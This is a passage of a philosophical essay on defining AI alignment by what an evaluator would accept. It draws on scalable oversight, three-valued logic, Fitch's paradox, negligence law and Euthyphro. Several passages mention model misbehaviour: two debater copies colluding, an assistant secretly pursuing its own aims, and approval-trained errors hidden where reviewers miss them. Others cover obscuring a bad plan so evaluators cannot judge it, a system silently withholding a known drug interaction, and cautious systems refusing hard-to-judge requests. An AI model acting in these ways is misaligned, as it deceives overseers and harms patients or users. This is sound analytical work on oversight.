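This definition may also be circular. If E can rely on the assistants only when they are aligned, then the definition becomes "S is aligned if E would accept its outputs with the help of aligned assistants", which uses the term it is meant to define. Amplification seems especially exposed to this problem, since H has to take the copies' answers largely on trust.

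Debate requires less of the AIs that assist the evaluator. Neither debater has to aim at the truth, provided that each aims to beat the other and that exposing a lie is a good way to win. But two copies of the same model might cooperate instead, and then the judge would hear only arguments that serve both debaters' goals. Whether they are really competing depends on those goals, so the definition would still rest on something other than the outputs of the system it evaluates.

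A more general reply is to build the evaluator in stages. Let E₀ be the unaided doctor. E₀ examines and accepts a simple assistant, X₁, whose work a doctor can check. The doctor with X₁ is a slightly better evaluator, E₁, who examines a slightly more capable assistant, X₂, and so on. No stage requires an evaluator to judge a vastly more capable system. The definition isn't circular, because "acceptable to E₅" refers only to earlier stages, the first of which is an ordinary doctor. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same hope for AI agents, that each generation can do the research needed to align the next if the gap in capability stays small. Their version also requires that the first generation isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own.

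Mistakes can still accumulate over small steps. If each stage has a 99% chance of approving only a trustworthy assistant, and one bad assistant spoils every later stage, the chance that all twenty stages succeed is about 82%. The true figure could be lower, because the mistakes may not be random. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training agents to win human approval concentrates their errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. E₀ can't test X₁ on distinctions that E₀ can't draw, and E₁ may then rely on X₁ for those same distinctions.

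Much depends on whether people can recognize a mistake they couldn't have found themselves. They usually can with drug interactions. The doctor who had never heard of the interaction between warfarin and fluconazole will understand it once an assistant points to the database entry, and will learn something that helps in judging the next assistant. With research proposals, the TASTE researchers often heard each other's reasons and still didn't converge with colleagues outside the conversation. Two hospitals might therefore start with equally good doctors and different assistants, approve every step for reasons that seemed sound at the time, and end up with evaluators who disagree about the plan, much as the two idealized Noras disagreed about the malaria charity.

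## Outputs that no evaluator can judge

Sometimes an evaluator reads an output carefully and still can't say whether to accept it. Both hospitals' evaluators, by contrast, would reach a verdict on the treatment plan. The family doctor reached one too, mistakenly approving the dangerous plan without hesitating.

A verdict can be missing for four different reasons, and only some of them leave the statement "this output is aligned" without a truth value:

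| Why there is no verdict | Example | Does the statement lack a truth value? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has judged the output yet | a treatment plan waiting in a queue | no |
| No actual evaluator could judge it | a 3,000-page proof in a field that no living mathematician knows | only if E is an actual person or group |
| No human could judge it, even with help | a plan whose effects unfold over sixty years | only if E has to be human |
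| Admissible idealizations disagree about it | the advice to give away half of Nora's inheritance | only if the definition doesn't choose one idealization |

The treatment plan in the queue is not a problem, because the schema concerns what E *would* say. Someone could read the proof after spending twenty years learning the field, so an idealized evaluator with that training has a verdict on it. Firth's ideal observer, who knows every non-ethical fact, would have a verdict on the sixty-year plan. In Nora's case, each idealized Nora has a firm verdict, but their verdicts conflict.

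### A proof and a river delta

An output can be too long for anyone to follow and still be easy to judge. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem in 200,000 lines of Lean, a formal language that lets a computer program check every step. The program can check the proof even if nobody ever reads all of it. Mathematicians still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions to make sure the system proved what they wanted, but those might fill only a page.

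Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, are less confident about such proofs. They rightly note that the formal statement may be wrong and that many tasks are hard to formalize. They also argue that if a formal proof is too long to inspect, people have to trust the AI system that wrote it. That seems mistaken when a separate program checks the proof, because people then have to trust the checker instead, and they can test it on other proofs.

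Suppose a government asks an AI system for a sixty-year plan for a river delta, covering where to build dikes, which farmland to give up to the sea and when to move towns. No program can check this plan. Simulations can test parts of it, but they depend on assumptions about rainfall, politics and where people will want to live. Even waiting sixty years wouldn't settle the matter, because future evaluators would see what happened under this plan but not what would have happened under another. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same divide in how developers train AI systems. Programs can score mathematical answers and code automatically, but when quality depends on long-term consequences, developers use learned scores that only approximate what they want.

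### Accepting what nobody has refuted

Marro and colleagues propose a way to compare AI models when people can no longer assess whole answers or verify an answer key. They call this situation the *post-comprehension regime*. They reason that someone who can't confirm a fifty-page proof may still be able to check a claim that line 12 doesn't follow from line 11.

1. One model writes a question and its own answer, and the other models look for faults in both. The question is dropped if they prove one.
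2. Another model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or points to a specific fault, such as a counterexample.
4. The two models can debate the alleged fault. A panel of other models then rules on it, and a person decides if the panel isn't unanimous.

An answer counts as correct if nobody proves a specific fault in it. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer has survived only these critics and that better critics might still refute it.

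They tried this with eight models and questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Of 1,897 attempts to answer valid questions, only 44 led to a dispute that a person had to settle. But some unrefuted answers were wrong. A stronger model compared 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Contradictions were much rarer between the answers of the best models (at most 0.4% of pairs).

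The experiment didn't reach the post-comprehension regime, since the questions included textbook exercises such as finding the singular points of a curve. To imitate a judge much weaker than the systems under test, Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with GPT-3.5, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This is encouraging only for fields where a wrong answer contains an error that somebody can point to and check. The delta plan may contain such an error, perhaps in its arithmetic. But if its real fault is a bad guess about where people will live in 2070, critics can dispute the guess today but can't prove it wrong. Marro and colleagues warn against extending the method to policy analysis without showing that it fits.

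### Three policies for missing verdicts

If E has no verdict on an output, "E would accept it" and "E would reject it" are both false, so the schema, read literally, makes the output neither aligned nor misaligned. The sentence "this output is aligned" lacks a truth value only if we stipulate that it is true when E accepts the output, false when E rejects it, and neither true nor false when E has no verdict. We could instead close this gap by counting every missing verdict as a rejection, or by counting every one as an acceptance.

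To compare these policies, suppose two systems receive the same 1,000 requests. The *useful* system answers all of them. E accepts 970 of its answers and has no verdict on the other 30. The *cautious* system gives the same 970 answers but declines the other 30 requests, and E accepts its refusals.

| A missing verdict counts as | Cautious system | Useful system |
|---|---|---|
| misaligned | aligned | misaligned |
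| aligned | aligned | aligned |
| undefined | aligned | neither |

**Counting outputs without a verdict as misaligned** gives developers a reason to build systems that avoid anything hard to judge, including a correct proof that no living mathematician could check. The policy seems safe only if refusals are easy to judge. If the system declines to plan for the delta, people stay behind the old dikes, and nobody can judge the consequences over sixty years of that choice either. When E has no verdict on any available option, including silence, every system counts as misaligned whatever it does.

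**Counting them as aligned** means that the useful system qualifies, but so does a system whose 30 unjudgeable answers are all harmful. Hubinger's definition of "impact aligned" counts them this way. A system can also get a bad plan counted as aligned by making it too convoluted for E to understand.

**Leaving them undefined** describes what E has said most accurately, but the government still has to decide whether to adopt the delta plan. This approach works better for failure rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a failure probability δ, and the useful system fails on between 0% and 3% of these requests. If δ is 5%, the system passes whatever the missing verdicts would have been, but if δ is 1%, we can't tell whether it passes. Dropping the 30 answers and reporting 970 acceptances out of 970 would be a mistake, because it implicitly assumes that they are no worse than the rest.

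Marro and colleagues use all three policies in one protocol. An answer counts as correct if nobody proves a fault in it, but counts against the model if a critic shows that it leaves out steps a judge would need, which removes the reward for obscurity. If the human adjudicators can't decide, the case is dropped. This combination is sensible for ranking models, where losing a few cases does little harm, but a government that has to decide about the delta can't drop the case.

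### The logic of a gap

The logician Stephen Kleene developed a three-valued scheme that shows how one gap affects a statement about a whole system. Give "this output is aligned" the value 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if it is neither. "All outputs of S are aligned" then gets the lowest value that any of the outputs has:

- If E accepts all 1,000 outputs, the value is 1.
- If E accepts 999 and has no verdict on one, the value is ½.
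- If E rejects even one, the value is 0, whatever happens with the others.

This matches the schema. One unjudgeable output in a million keeps the general statement from being true. "At least 99% of S's outputs are aligned" can still be true, because a verdict on that one output couldn't change whether it is.

Kleene's scheme fits the delta plan, on which no human evaluator has a verdict. It fits Nora less well, because several idealizations of her have definite verdicts. *Supervaluation* uses those verdicts by counting an output as aligned if every admissible idealization accepts it, misaligned if every one rejects it, and indeterminate otherwise.

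Earlier, Nora had two idealizations. After *full exposure* she has read the novel that turns people into egoists, and after *trusted steps* she has avoided it. Add a third, *trusted company*, in which she spends a year discussing the same facts with friends she chose beforehand and never comes across the novel. Her AI system produces four outputs:

| Output | Full exposure | Trusted steps | Trusted company | Result |
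|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct tax return | accept | accept | accept | aligned |
| Advice to give half the money to a malaria charity | reject | accept | accept | indeterminate |
| Advice to spend that half on a yacht | accept | reject | reject | indeterminate |
| A transfer of all the money to a swindler | reject | reject | reject | misaligned |

Two of the three idealized Noras accept the advice about the charity, but that majority doesn't settle anything, because one could change it by imagining more Noras who had read the novel.

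Now take a system that produces only the first three outputs, giving its two pieces of advice on different days. On Kleene's scheme, "all its outputs are aligned" has the value ½, the lowest of 1, ½ and ½. On supervaluation, the statement is false because it is false on every idealization. The fully exposed Nora rejects the advice about the charity, and the other two reject the advice about the yacht. The system is therefore misaligned, although no single output is. Similarly, "at least one of the two pieces of advice is aligned" is true on every idealization, but Kleene's scheme gives it ½. Kleene's scheme misses both results because it depends only on the value of each output, not on which Nora rejected it.

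Supervaluation therefore tells us more when idealizations disagree, and it can't help with the delta plan if none of the evaluators has a verdict. Its results also depend on which idealizations we admit. Admitting another one can make a determinate output indeterminate, but never the reverse. If we admitted a Nora who had concluded on reflection that she deserved to be robbed, even the transfer to the swindler would become indeterminate.

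### Truths that nobody can establish

The British philosopher Michael Dummett asked what follows if truth can't go beyond the evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains that, on his *anti-realist* view, understanding a sentence means being able to recognize what would count as evidence for or against it. There is then no guarantee that every sentence is either true or false.

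The encyclopedia illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A realist can suppose that this holds for all the infinitely many even numbers even if no proof exists. For an *intuitionist*, only a proof could make the conjecture true, so if there is neither a proof nor a counterexample, it has no truth value.

Anyone who defines alignment by possible verdicts must, like an intuitionist, give up some ordinary reasoning. Suppose an official argues that if the delta plan is aligned, installing flood sirens does no harm, and if it isn't, the sirens will save lives, so the government should install them. A realist can accept this argument as it stands, but an intuitionist must first establish which of the two holds. Supervaluation gives up less here, because "the output is aligned or it isn't" is true on every idealization,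 even when neither half is true on all of them.

Dummett's anti-realist only refuses to *assume* that every statement has a truth value, which is weaker than claiming that a particular statement lacks one. Dummett also thought that disputes between realists and anti-realists should be settled subject by subject, so someone could be an anti-realist about arithmetic and a realist about the past. Someone could likewise be an anti-realist about alignment and a realist about floods.

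A short proof challenges the view that every truth could be known by somebody. It appeared in Fitch's *A logical analysis of some value concepts* (1963), which credits it to an anonymous referee who read an earlier paper in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the referee was the logician Alonzo Church. Let Kp mean "somebody at some time knows that p".

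1. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it: p ∧ ¬Kp.
2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know this one, so K(p ∧ ¬Kp) is possible.
3. But anyone who knew it would know its first half, so Kp would be true.
4. They would also know its second half. People can know only what is true, so ¬Kp would be true as well.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know what step 1 describes.

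So if there is any truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody *could* know.

An output can be such a truth. Suppose one chatbot writes "Caesar had an odd number of hairs when he died, and nobody will ever know it", and another writes the same sentence with "even" instead of "odd". If nobody ever finds out which it was, one of the two sentences is true, but nobody could know that it is. So if the standard for acceptance is accuracy, no evaluator in our world could tell which output meets it, however much help they had. A standard that also required evidence would reject both outputs, which seems reasonable. The proof doesn't show that nobody could judge the delta plan, and someone who thinks people could in principle judge every practical plan can still accept the proof.

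It matters more for fully informed evaluators, and Fitch's own concern was close to this. He held roughly that something is valuable to a person if there is a truth such that, if she knew it, she would desire the thing. If the truth is unknowable, she couldn't possibly know it. On the usual logic of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition, so everything would be valuable to her. Fitch therefore limited his account to truths that people can know. An evaluator who knows "all the facts" about a drug needs a similar limit, because one of those facts may be that nobody ever discovers a certain interaction. If E joined our world and knew about the interaction, it would no longer be true that nobody discovers it. E could instead judge our world from outside, as Firth's observer seems to, but then the definition doesn't guarantee that anybody in the world could learn the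 verdict.

Intuitionists can reject the last step, from "no truth is unknown" to "every truth is known to somebody". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they must still accept that a statement is false if nobody ever knows it to be true. For example, if nobody ever knew that a drug was killing patients, it would follow that the drug was not killing them.

### Options on a par

An evaluator may know everything relevant about two options and still be unable to rank them. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives the example of a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Philosophers usually explain such cases in one of three ways: one career is better or they are equally good, but people can't tell which; the careers can't be compared; or "better" is too vague to give a definite ranking. Chang adds a fourth possibility, that the two are *on a par*, meaning that they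 are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The argument against equality is that if the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better choice, but many people would find the choice just as hard as before. To show that such options are still comparable, Chang uses a chain of small changes. Mozart is plainly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. Chang then imagines the sculptor improving a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no small improvement can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap by removing grains one at a time. A reader might find that objection hard to dismiss, but the argument against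 equality doesn't depend on the chain.

This affects how the definition should describe the standard of acceptance. Suppose an AI system recommends accounting. If E accepts only outputs that are *at least as good as every alternative*, E must reject accounting, and would have to reject skydiving too. E would accept either one if the standard were only that *no alternative is better*. The two standards agree whenever E can rank all the options, so developers could easily overlook the difference. The reward models used in RLHF can't represent parity, because they give every answer a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

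E can also give a verdict when options are on a par, since it can accept both recommendations without ranking them. This doesn't settle what a system should do when it has to choose one. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that tossing a coin is permissible when the options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but not when they are on a par. She proposes that AI systems should recognize choices between options on a par and leave them to people. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she adds that people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, and that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values.

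It isn't obvious why a coin toss would be wrong if neither option is better. But if Chang is right, two systems could make the same recommendation and only one would have made it properly, and outputs alone may not reveal the difference. Her remedy fits an output-based definition better, because E can check whether the system presented both careers and left the decision to the user.

### Harm without a verdict

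Suppose the government adopts the delta plan, and in 2071 the sea breaks through a dike and drowns 400 people. A realist will say that these people died whether or not anyone could have judged the plan, and that a definition under which the plan was neither aligned nor misaligned leaves out what mattered about it.

The realist is clearly right about the deaths. It is less clear that there is always a fact about whether the plan *harmed* people overall, because that depends on how many would have drowned under another plan, and sixty years of different decisions about dikes and towns might not have had one definite outcome. An easier case is an AI system recommending a food additive that slightly raises everyone's risk of dying. The additive kills people even if nobody can ever separate its effect from that of other causes.

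A defender of the output-based definition can reply that "no verdict" concerns only alignment, not harm. This is consistent, and Dummett's subject-by-subject approach allows it. But people wanted aligned systems largely to avoid harm, and a definition that doesn't classify the additive doesn't help them do that. The defender could count outputs without a verdict as misaligned, which would include the additive. But the reason for doing so would be that unjudgeable outputs might be harmful, so the defender would be relying on a standard other than acceptance.

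The defender could also appeal to an omniscient observer, who would reject the additive and probably have a view on the delta. There would then be a verdict again, but nobody could find out what it is.

A more practical answer is to change what E judges. E could ask whether the delta plan was reasonable given what anyone could know when the system wrote it, as Großmann suggests for judging AI systems in general. E might well be able to judge that, and could accept a sound plan that later went wrong. The government could also ask for a different output, such as a plan for the first ten years, with gauges to test its assumptions and dikes that engineers could still move. E can judge much more of this plan than of the original. This approach works less well for a dam that must stand in one place for a century.

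## The reasonable person standard in law

Courts have long judged decisions that people made without knowing the outcome. In a negligence case, someone seeks compensation for harm caused by another person's carelessness, and the court compares what the defendant did with what a *reasonable person* would have done in the same circumstances. The reasonable person takes ordinary care and has ordinary knowledge. This person is far less idealized than Firth's ideal observer, but is still an ideal, because the reasonable person is never careless, as average people sometimes are.

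### A haystack and a chemist

The classic case is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which an English court decided in 1837. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people repeatedly warned him that this stack might. His stock was insured, and when advised to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack caught fire, and the flames destroyed his neighbour's cottages.

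Menlove's lawyer argued that the jury should have asked only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because he wasn't to blame for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this because he thought that people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet, so a standard based on each person's judgment would be no rule at all. He held that the jury had been right to compare Menlove with "a man of ordinary prudence".

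This standard suits an output-based definition rather well, because the jury didn't need to find out whether Menlove sincerely believed the hay was safe. Two farmers who build the same stack and ignore the same warnings are equally careless, even if one is foolish and the other indifferent. The schema needs a small change, though, because an ideal observer reacts to what somebody else does, whereas the reasonable person, like the imagined professionals in developers' documents, acts. An output would then be acceptable if a reasonable person could have produced it in the circumstances, and several outputs might qualify.

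Tindal also mentions a chemist who leaves together two ingredients that are harmless separately but can catch fire when combined. He has no doubt that the chemist must pay for the damage. A doctor who adds fluconazole to warfarin without changing the dose has done something similar. Courts compare doctors with other doctors, not with people in general.

But even a careful person's knowledge has limits. In *Blyth v Birmingham*, an English case from 1856, one of the most severe frosts ever known had dislodged a water company's fire plug. A judge asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident. The lawyer for the flooded householder replied that "a scientific man" could have, but the company won. By this standard, a treatment plan is acceptable if its only fault is an interaction that nobody has discovered.

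Großmann has a similar example from drug research. An AI system helps a company optimize a protein interaction, and a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same work could be misused. A court that judged the help by what people knew at the time would find nothing wrong with it. The court would reach the same verdict on the food additive that kills people undetectably, which is harder to accept.

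### The price of a precaution

The phrase "ordinary prudence" doesn't specify how much care is enough. The best-known attempt to specify it is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a pier in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

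The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases and proposed that the answer depends on three quantities: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting harm, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L.

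The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so an accident was fairly likely. But Hand counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The court decided only that an attendant should have been on board during the working hours of daylight, unless he had an excuse. It did not decide whether one had to be there at night, and it let the owner recover two-thirds of the damage from the sinking.

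The formula also applies to decisions about deploying AI. Suppose a hospital wants to install a system that will draft 20,000 treatment plans a year. Tests suggest that 1 plan in 2,000 would cause a serious bleed if nobody corrected it, or 10 bleeds a year. The hospital estimates the cost of each bleed at $50,000 and considers two precautions: software that checks for drug interactions and a pharmacist who reads every plan.

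| Precaution | Yearly burden | Bleeds prevented | Expected harm prevented | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $60,000 | 8 of 10 | $400,000 | yes |
| Pharmacist, if there is no software | $300,000 | 9 of 10 | $450,000 | yes |
| Pharmacist as well as software | $300,000 | 1 of the remaining 2 | $50,000 | no |

The comparison has to use the harm that each precaution would prevent, not all the harm that might occur. A hospital that installs the software and does without the pharmacist has therefore taken reasonable care, even though two patients a year will still bleed. This standard is very different from a definition that counts a system as misaligned as soon as E rejects one output.

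The result depends on the estimates. If the true rate were 1 plan in 20,000, the software would prevent $40,000 of harm a year, less than its price, and the hospital could reasonably do without it. The result changes at 1.5 bleeds a year, or about 1 plan in 13,000, and a small trial couldn't establish so low a rate with much confidence. No one can look up the $50,000 figure for a bleed either, because it depends on which harms are counted. An administrator who counted only the hospital's own bill might put a bleed at $5,000, and the software would again seem too expensive. People can use the formula to combine their estimates and values, but they have to supply the values themselves.

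The standard can also demand more of an AI system than of a person. Checking all 120 pairs among sixteen drugs would take a doctor a long time, but software can do it almost instantly. When B, the burden of taking a precaution, is close to zero, even a small risk makes it careless to skip the check.

### Jurors who know the ending

Courts use the reasonable person as a measure, and an actual judge or jury has to apply it. Tindal wasn't worried by this, because he thought juries had always managed to do so. But jurors differ in at least one important way from the person they are imagining, because they know an accident has happened.

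Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much this matters. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. Debris caught under the bridge could dam the river and cause a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An operator, who would cost the city $100,000 a year, could prevent this by raising the bridge in time. By Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

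One group acted as a planning committee that had to decide in advance whether to have an operator. The others acted as jurors in a case where the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery in the bridge's first winter. Everyone heard nearly the same evidence about the river, and the jurors were told to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

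| Group | Favoured the operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors warned about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most of the jurors found the city negligent for a choice that three-quarters of the committee would have made. The judge's warning to think of other ways events could have gone made almost no difference. The students decided without the discussion a real jury would have, and heard nothing about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the error might be the committee's, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't yet materialized.

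Part of the gap could even come from sound reasoning about the wrong question. Suppose a juror gives an 80% chance that the yearly risk of a flood is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The overall risk is then 8%, too low to justify the operator. If a flood happens in the first winter, which is four times as likely if the yearly risk is 20%, the juror should now consider the two possibilities equally probable, and the estimate rises to 12.5%. The juror has learned something about the river that the city couldn't have known when it made its decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for having no consistent approach to this, although an outcome can sometimes be legitimate evidence of how good a decision was.

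Professional training doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges showed it too. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022), however, describes one jury instruction as a promising way to reduce the bias.

Evaluators of AI systems can remove hindsight more easily than courts can. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting a trial so that jurors judge the conduct before they learn the outcome, but doubt that this would stop jurors from guessing that there had been an accident. A hospital can give its reviewers a random mixture of old plans, with the records the system had at the time, and not tell them which patients bled. This removes hindsight but none of the reviewers' other limits, such as ignorance of an interaction.

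### What people do and what they ought to do

Lawyers disagree about whether "reasonable" describes how people behave or how they should behave. If the standard is statistical, a hospital that does what most hospitals do is not negligent, whereas most hospitals could be negligent under a normative standard.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) summarizes a 2018 experiment in which the legal scholar Kevin Tobia asked more than 200 ordinary people about thirteen quantities, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. Their answers for the *reasonable* amount fell between their answers for the *average* amount and the *ideal* one. People seem to start from what is normal and adjust it towards what would be best, which makes the standard partly statistical and partly normative. It is less demanding than Jha and colleagues' standard of "maximally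 competent" output.

Hand's formula doesn't appear to describe this correction. Across four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that people's judgments of reasonableness depended on what others did, not on whether a precaution was worth its cost. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports the figures for one of these experiments, in which 99 people rated negligence on a 21-point scale. Participants rated someone who omitted a precaution at 15.3 on average when 90% of people took it, and at 10.3 when only 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed the ratings by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance.

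Courts have refused to treat custom as the test of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". His reasoning applies with some force to AI, because if every developer skipped the interaction check, a purely statistical standard would make skipping it reasonable, and each system would be acceptable because the others were equally bad. Jurors who think like Jaeger's participants might still find the omission reasonable, whatever the judge told them about costs and benefits.

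### Whose reasonableness?

A reasonable person also has to have a particular point of view. Kerry Ellison, who worked for the US tax agency, complained in 1987 that a colleague had written her love letters and talked about sex. The agency denied her complaint, and a federal district court rejected her case. The Los Angeles Times' *Who's Reasonable When Sexual Harassment Charges Fly?* reports that an appeals court reversed that decision in *Ellison v. Brady* (1991). It held that "a reasonable woman" could find the conduct serious enough to create an abusive working environment. The judges feared that a sex-blind standard would in practice reflect a man's point of view.

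Menlove had also asked the court to adapt the standard to him, and lost. The difference seems to be that his limitation would have excused him from taking care of his neighbour's property, while Ellison's perspective helped the court see what the letters were like to receive. But that explanation depends on a view about which differences between people should count. The court used the standard of a reasonable man when the complainant was a man, and a later case listed other traits the standard might include, such as race. If the standard included all of a person's traits, it would become that person's own judgment, which Tindal rejected as a standard.

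In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg study which features people include in their idea of a reasonable person, and sort those features by how relevant, controllable and normal they seem. A court can learn from such results which features people include, but not which ones they should include. The same difficulty arises with a health chatbot, because a reasonable oncologist might give a blunt survival estimate that a reasonable patient would not want to hear.

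### Reasonable machines and simulated jurors

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) proposes using the legal standard to guide what behaviour developers build into models and test for. It argues that AI systems increasingly do things that people used to do, and that American law already has a way of judging how people do them. For medical advice, the natural version would be a professional standard of care, which compares the advice with what a competent doctor or pharmacist would give.

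One could also compare a system with a *reasonable AI system*. This standard would account for what software does better than people, such as checking 120 pairs of drugs without getting tired. It would also excuse any failing that most AI systems share, unless courts were as sceptical of that defence as Hand was of tugboat owners' appeal to common practice. Holding a system to the human or the AI standard, whichever is higher for the task, would avoid both problems, although a system could then be at fault for a mistake that every doctor and every other system would have made.

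Language models might also help find out what people consider reasonable. Judges usually guess, because surveys are slow and expensive. Arbel tested whether models could stand in for survey participants by repeating three published studies with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the main version, each simulated participant was a model instructed to play a person with a given age, job and political outlook. Each scenario went to a fresh session, so that a model's answers about one could not influence its answers about another.

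In the repeat of Jaeger's study, six of the seven models (all but Gemini 2.5 Pro) gave common practice more weight than cost, as people do, although legal textbooks recommend the opposite. But changing how many people took the precaution moved the models' ratings by 9.7 points, about twice as much as it moved people's, and changing its cost moved them by 4.4 points, about four times as much. Arbel concludes that models are better at indicating which factors matter to people than how much they matter.

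He suggests that courts use them like a dictionary, which a judge can consult and overrule. They are most useful when the legal question is about what people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. When the standard is normative, a simulation can only show a judge that ordinary people would have decided differently.

Patel and colleagues made a broader comparison. They asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered the same questions while the rest gave the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly lay within the range of the human ones. On some questions, however, the typical answers were far apart:

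| Reasonable amount | Median person | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues read this as a tendency to favour governments and companies, though some of it may be recall. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing people, so the models could have been repeating that rule instead of making the judgment the question called for. Most of them also answered 24 hours for the landlord, which is a common legal minimum.

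The models' answers varied much less than people's on most of the questions. Twelve simulated jurors that all give the answer "24 hours" may amount to little more than one opinion, and a court that relied on them would see agreement where the public is divided. Across all the questions, the models' answers were also somewhat closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research, but a simulated "reasonable person" like this could bring back the bias that worried the judges in *Ellison*.

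### What the defendant knew

The main advantage of the reasonable person standard for defining alignment is that people can apply it before they know all the facts, even to the plan for the river delta. The verdicts are imperfect, but courts can correct them through procedures such as appeals, whereas there is no procedure for appealing one ideal observer's judgment to another.

The standard depends on more than the output, because the same act can be careful or careless according to what the actor could have known. One of the judges in *Vaughan v. Menlove* stressed the five weeks of warnings, and without them the same haystack might have led to a different verdict. An output-based definition can accommodate this, because the context in the verdict function V_E(o, c) can include every warning, record and database available to the system. The evaluator can then ask what a reasonable person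 would have made of them.

The system's actual knowledge is harder to accommodate. Suppose two systems draft the same plan, which includes fluconazole, from the same records. The records don't mention warfarin, but a blood test contains a clue that the patient takes it, faint enough that a competent doctor could reasonably miss it. The first system misses the clue. The second works out that the patient takes warfarin and includes fluconazole anyway, without mentioning the warfarin. Courts generally expect people to use any special knowledge they have, so the first plan is acceptable and the second is not. The verdicts differ even though the outputs and contexts are identical, because they depend on what each system knew, which is not a fact about its behavior.

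Other parts of the law go further and consider intent, as when they distinguish murder from a careless killing. Strict liability looks less at the actor, so the maker of a defective product may have to pay for the harm it causes however careful the maker was. Such a standard would treat the two plans alike, but it would also give up the allowance for honest uncertainty that made negligence attractive.

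A defender of the output-based definition could keep that allowance by judging both systems only on what a competent doctor would have learned from the records. The definition would then depend only on outputs and their contexts, and the system that knew about the warfarin and kept quiet would count as aligned.

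## Does acceptance make an output aligned, or reveal that it is?

Someone who objects to that result will probably say that a competent doctor's acceptance is only a sign that a plan is safe, and in this case a misleading one. A defender can answer that "aligned" just means acceptable to such a doctor. The best-known version of this dispute is about holiness and is more than two thousand years old.

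### Euthyphro and the gods

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, which the online library Perseus has in translation, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. His father had tied up a servant who had killed somebody, and the servant died before his father found out what to do with him. Euthyphro thinks the prosecution is holy, and Socrates wants to know what holiness is. Euthyphro answers that it is whatever the gods love. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so an act that pleases Zeus but not Cronus would be both holy and unholy. He suggests an amendment: what all the gods love is holy, what they all hate is unholy, and what some love and others hate is neither or both. (Supervaluation treats Nora's idealizations in much the same way.)

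Socrates then asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether things are holy because the gods love them. Euthyphro chooses the first answer, and Socrates argues that this is incompatible with his definition:

1. Things are god-loved because the gods love them, just as things are carried because somebody carries them. The gods don't love them because they are god-loved.
2. The gods love holy things because they are holy.
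3. If "holy" and "god-loved" were the same, we could replace "holy" with "god-loved" in step 2. The gods would then love things because they are god-loved, which step 1 denies.
4. So being holy and being god-loved are different.

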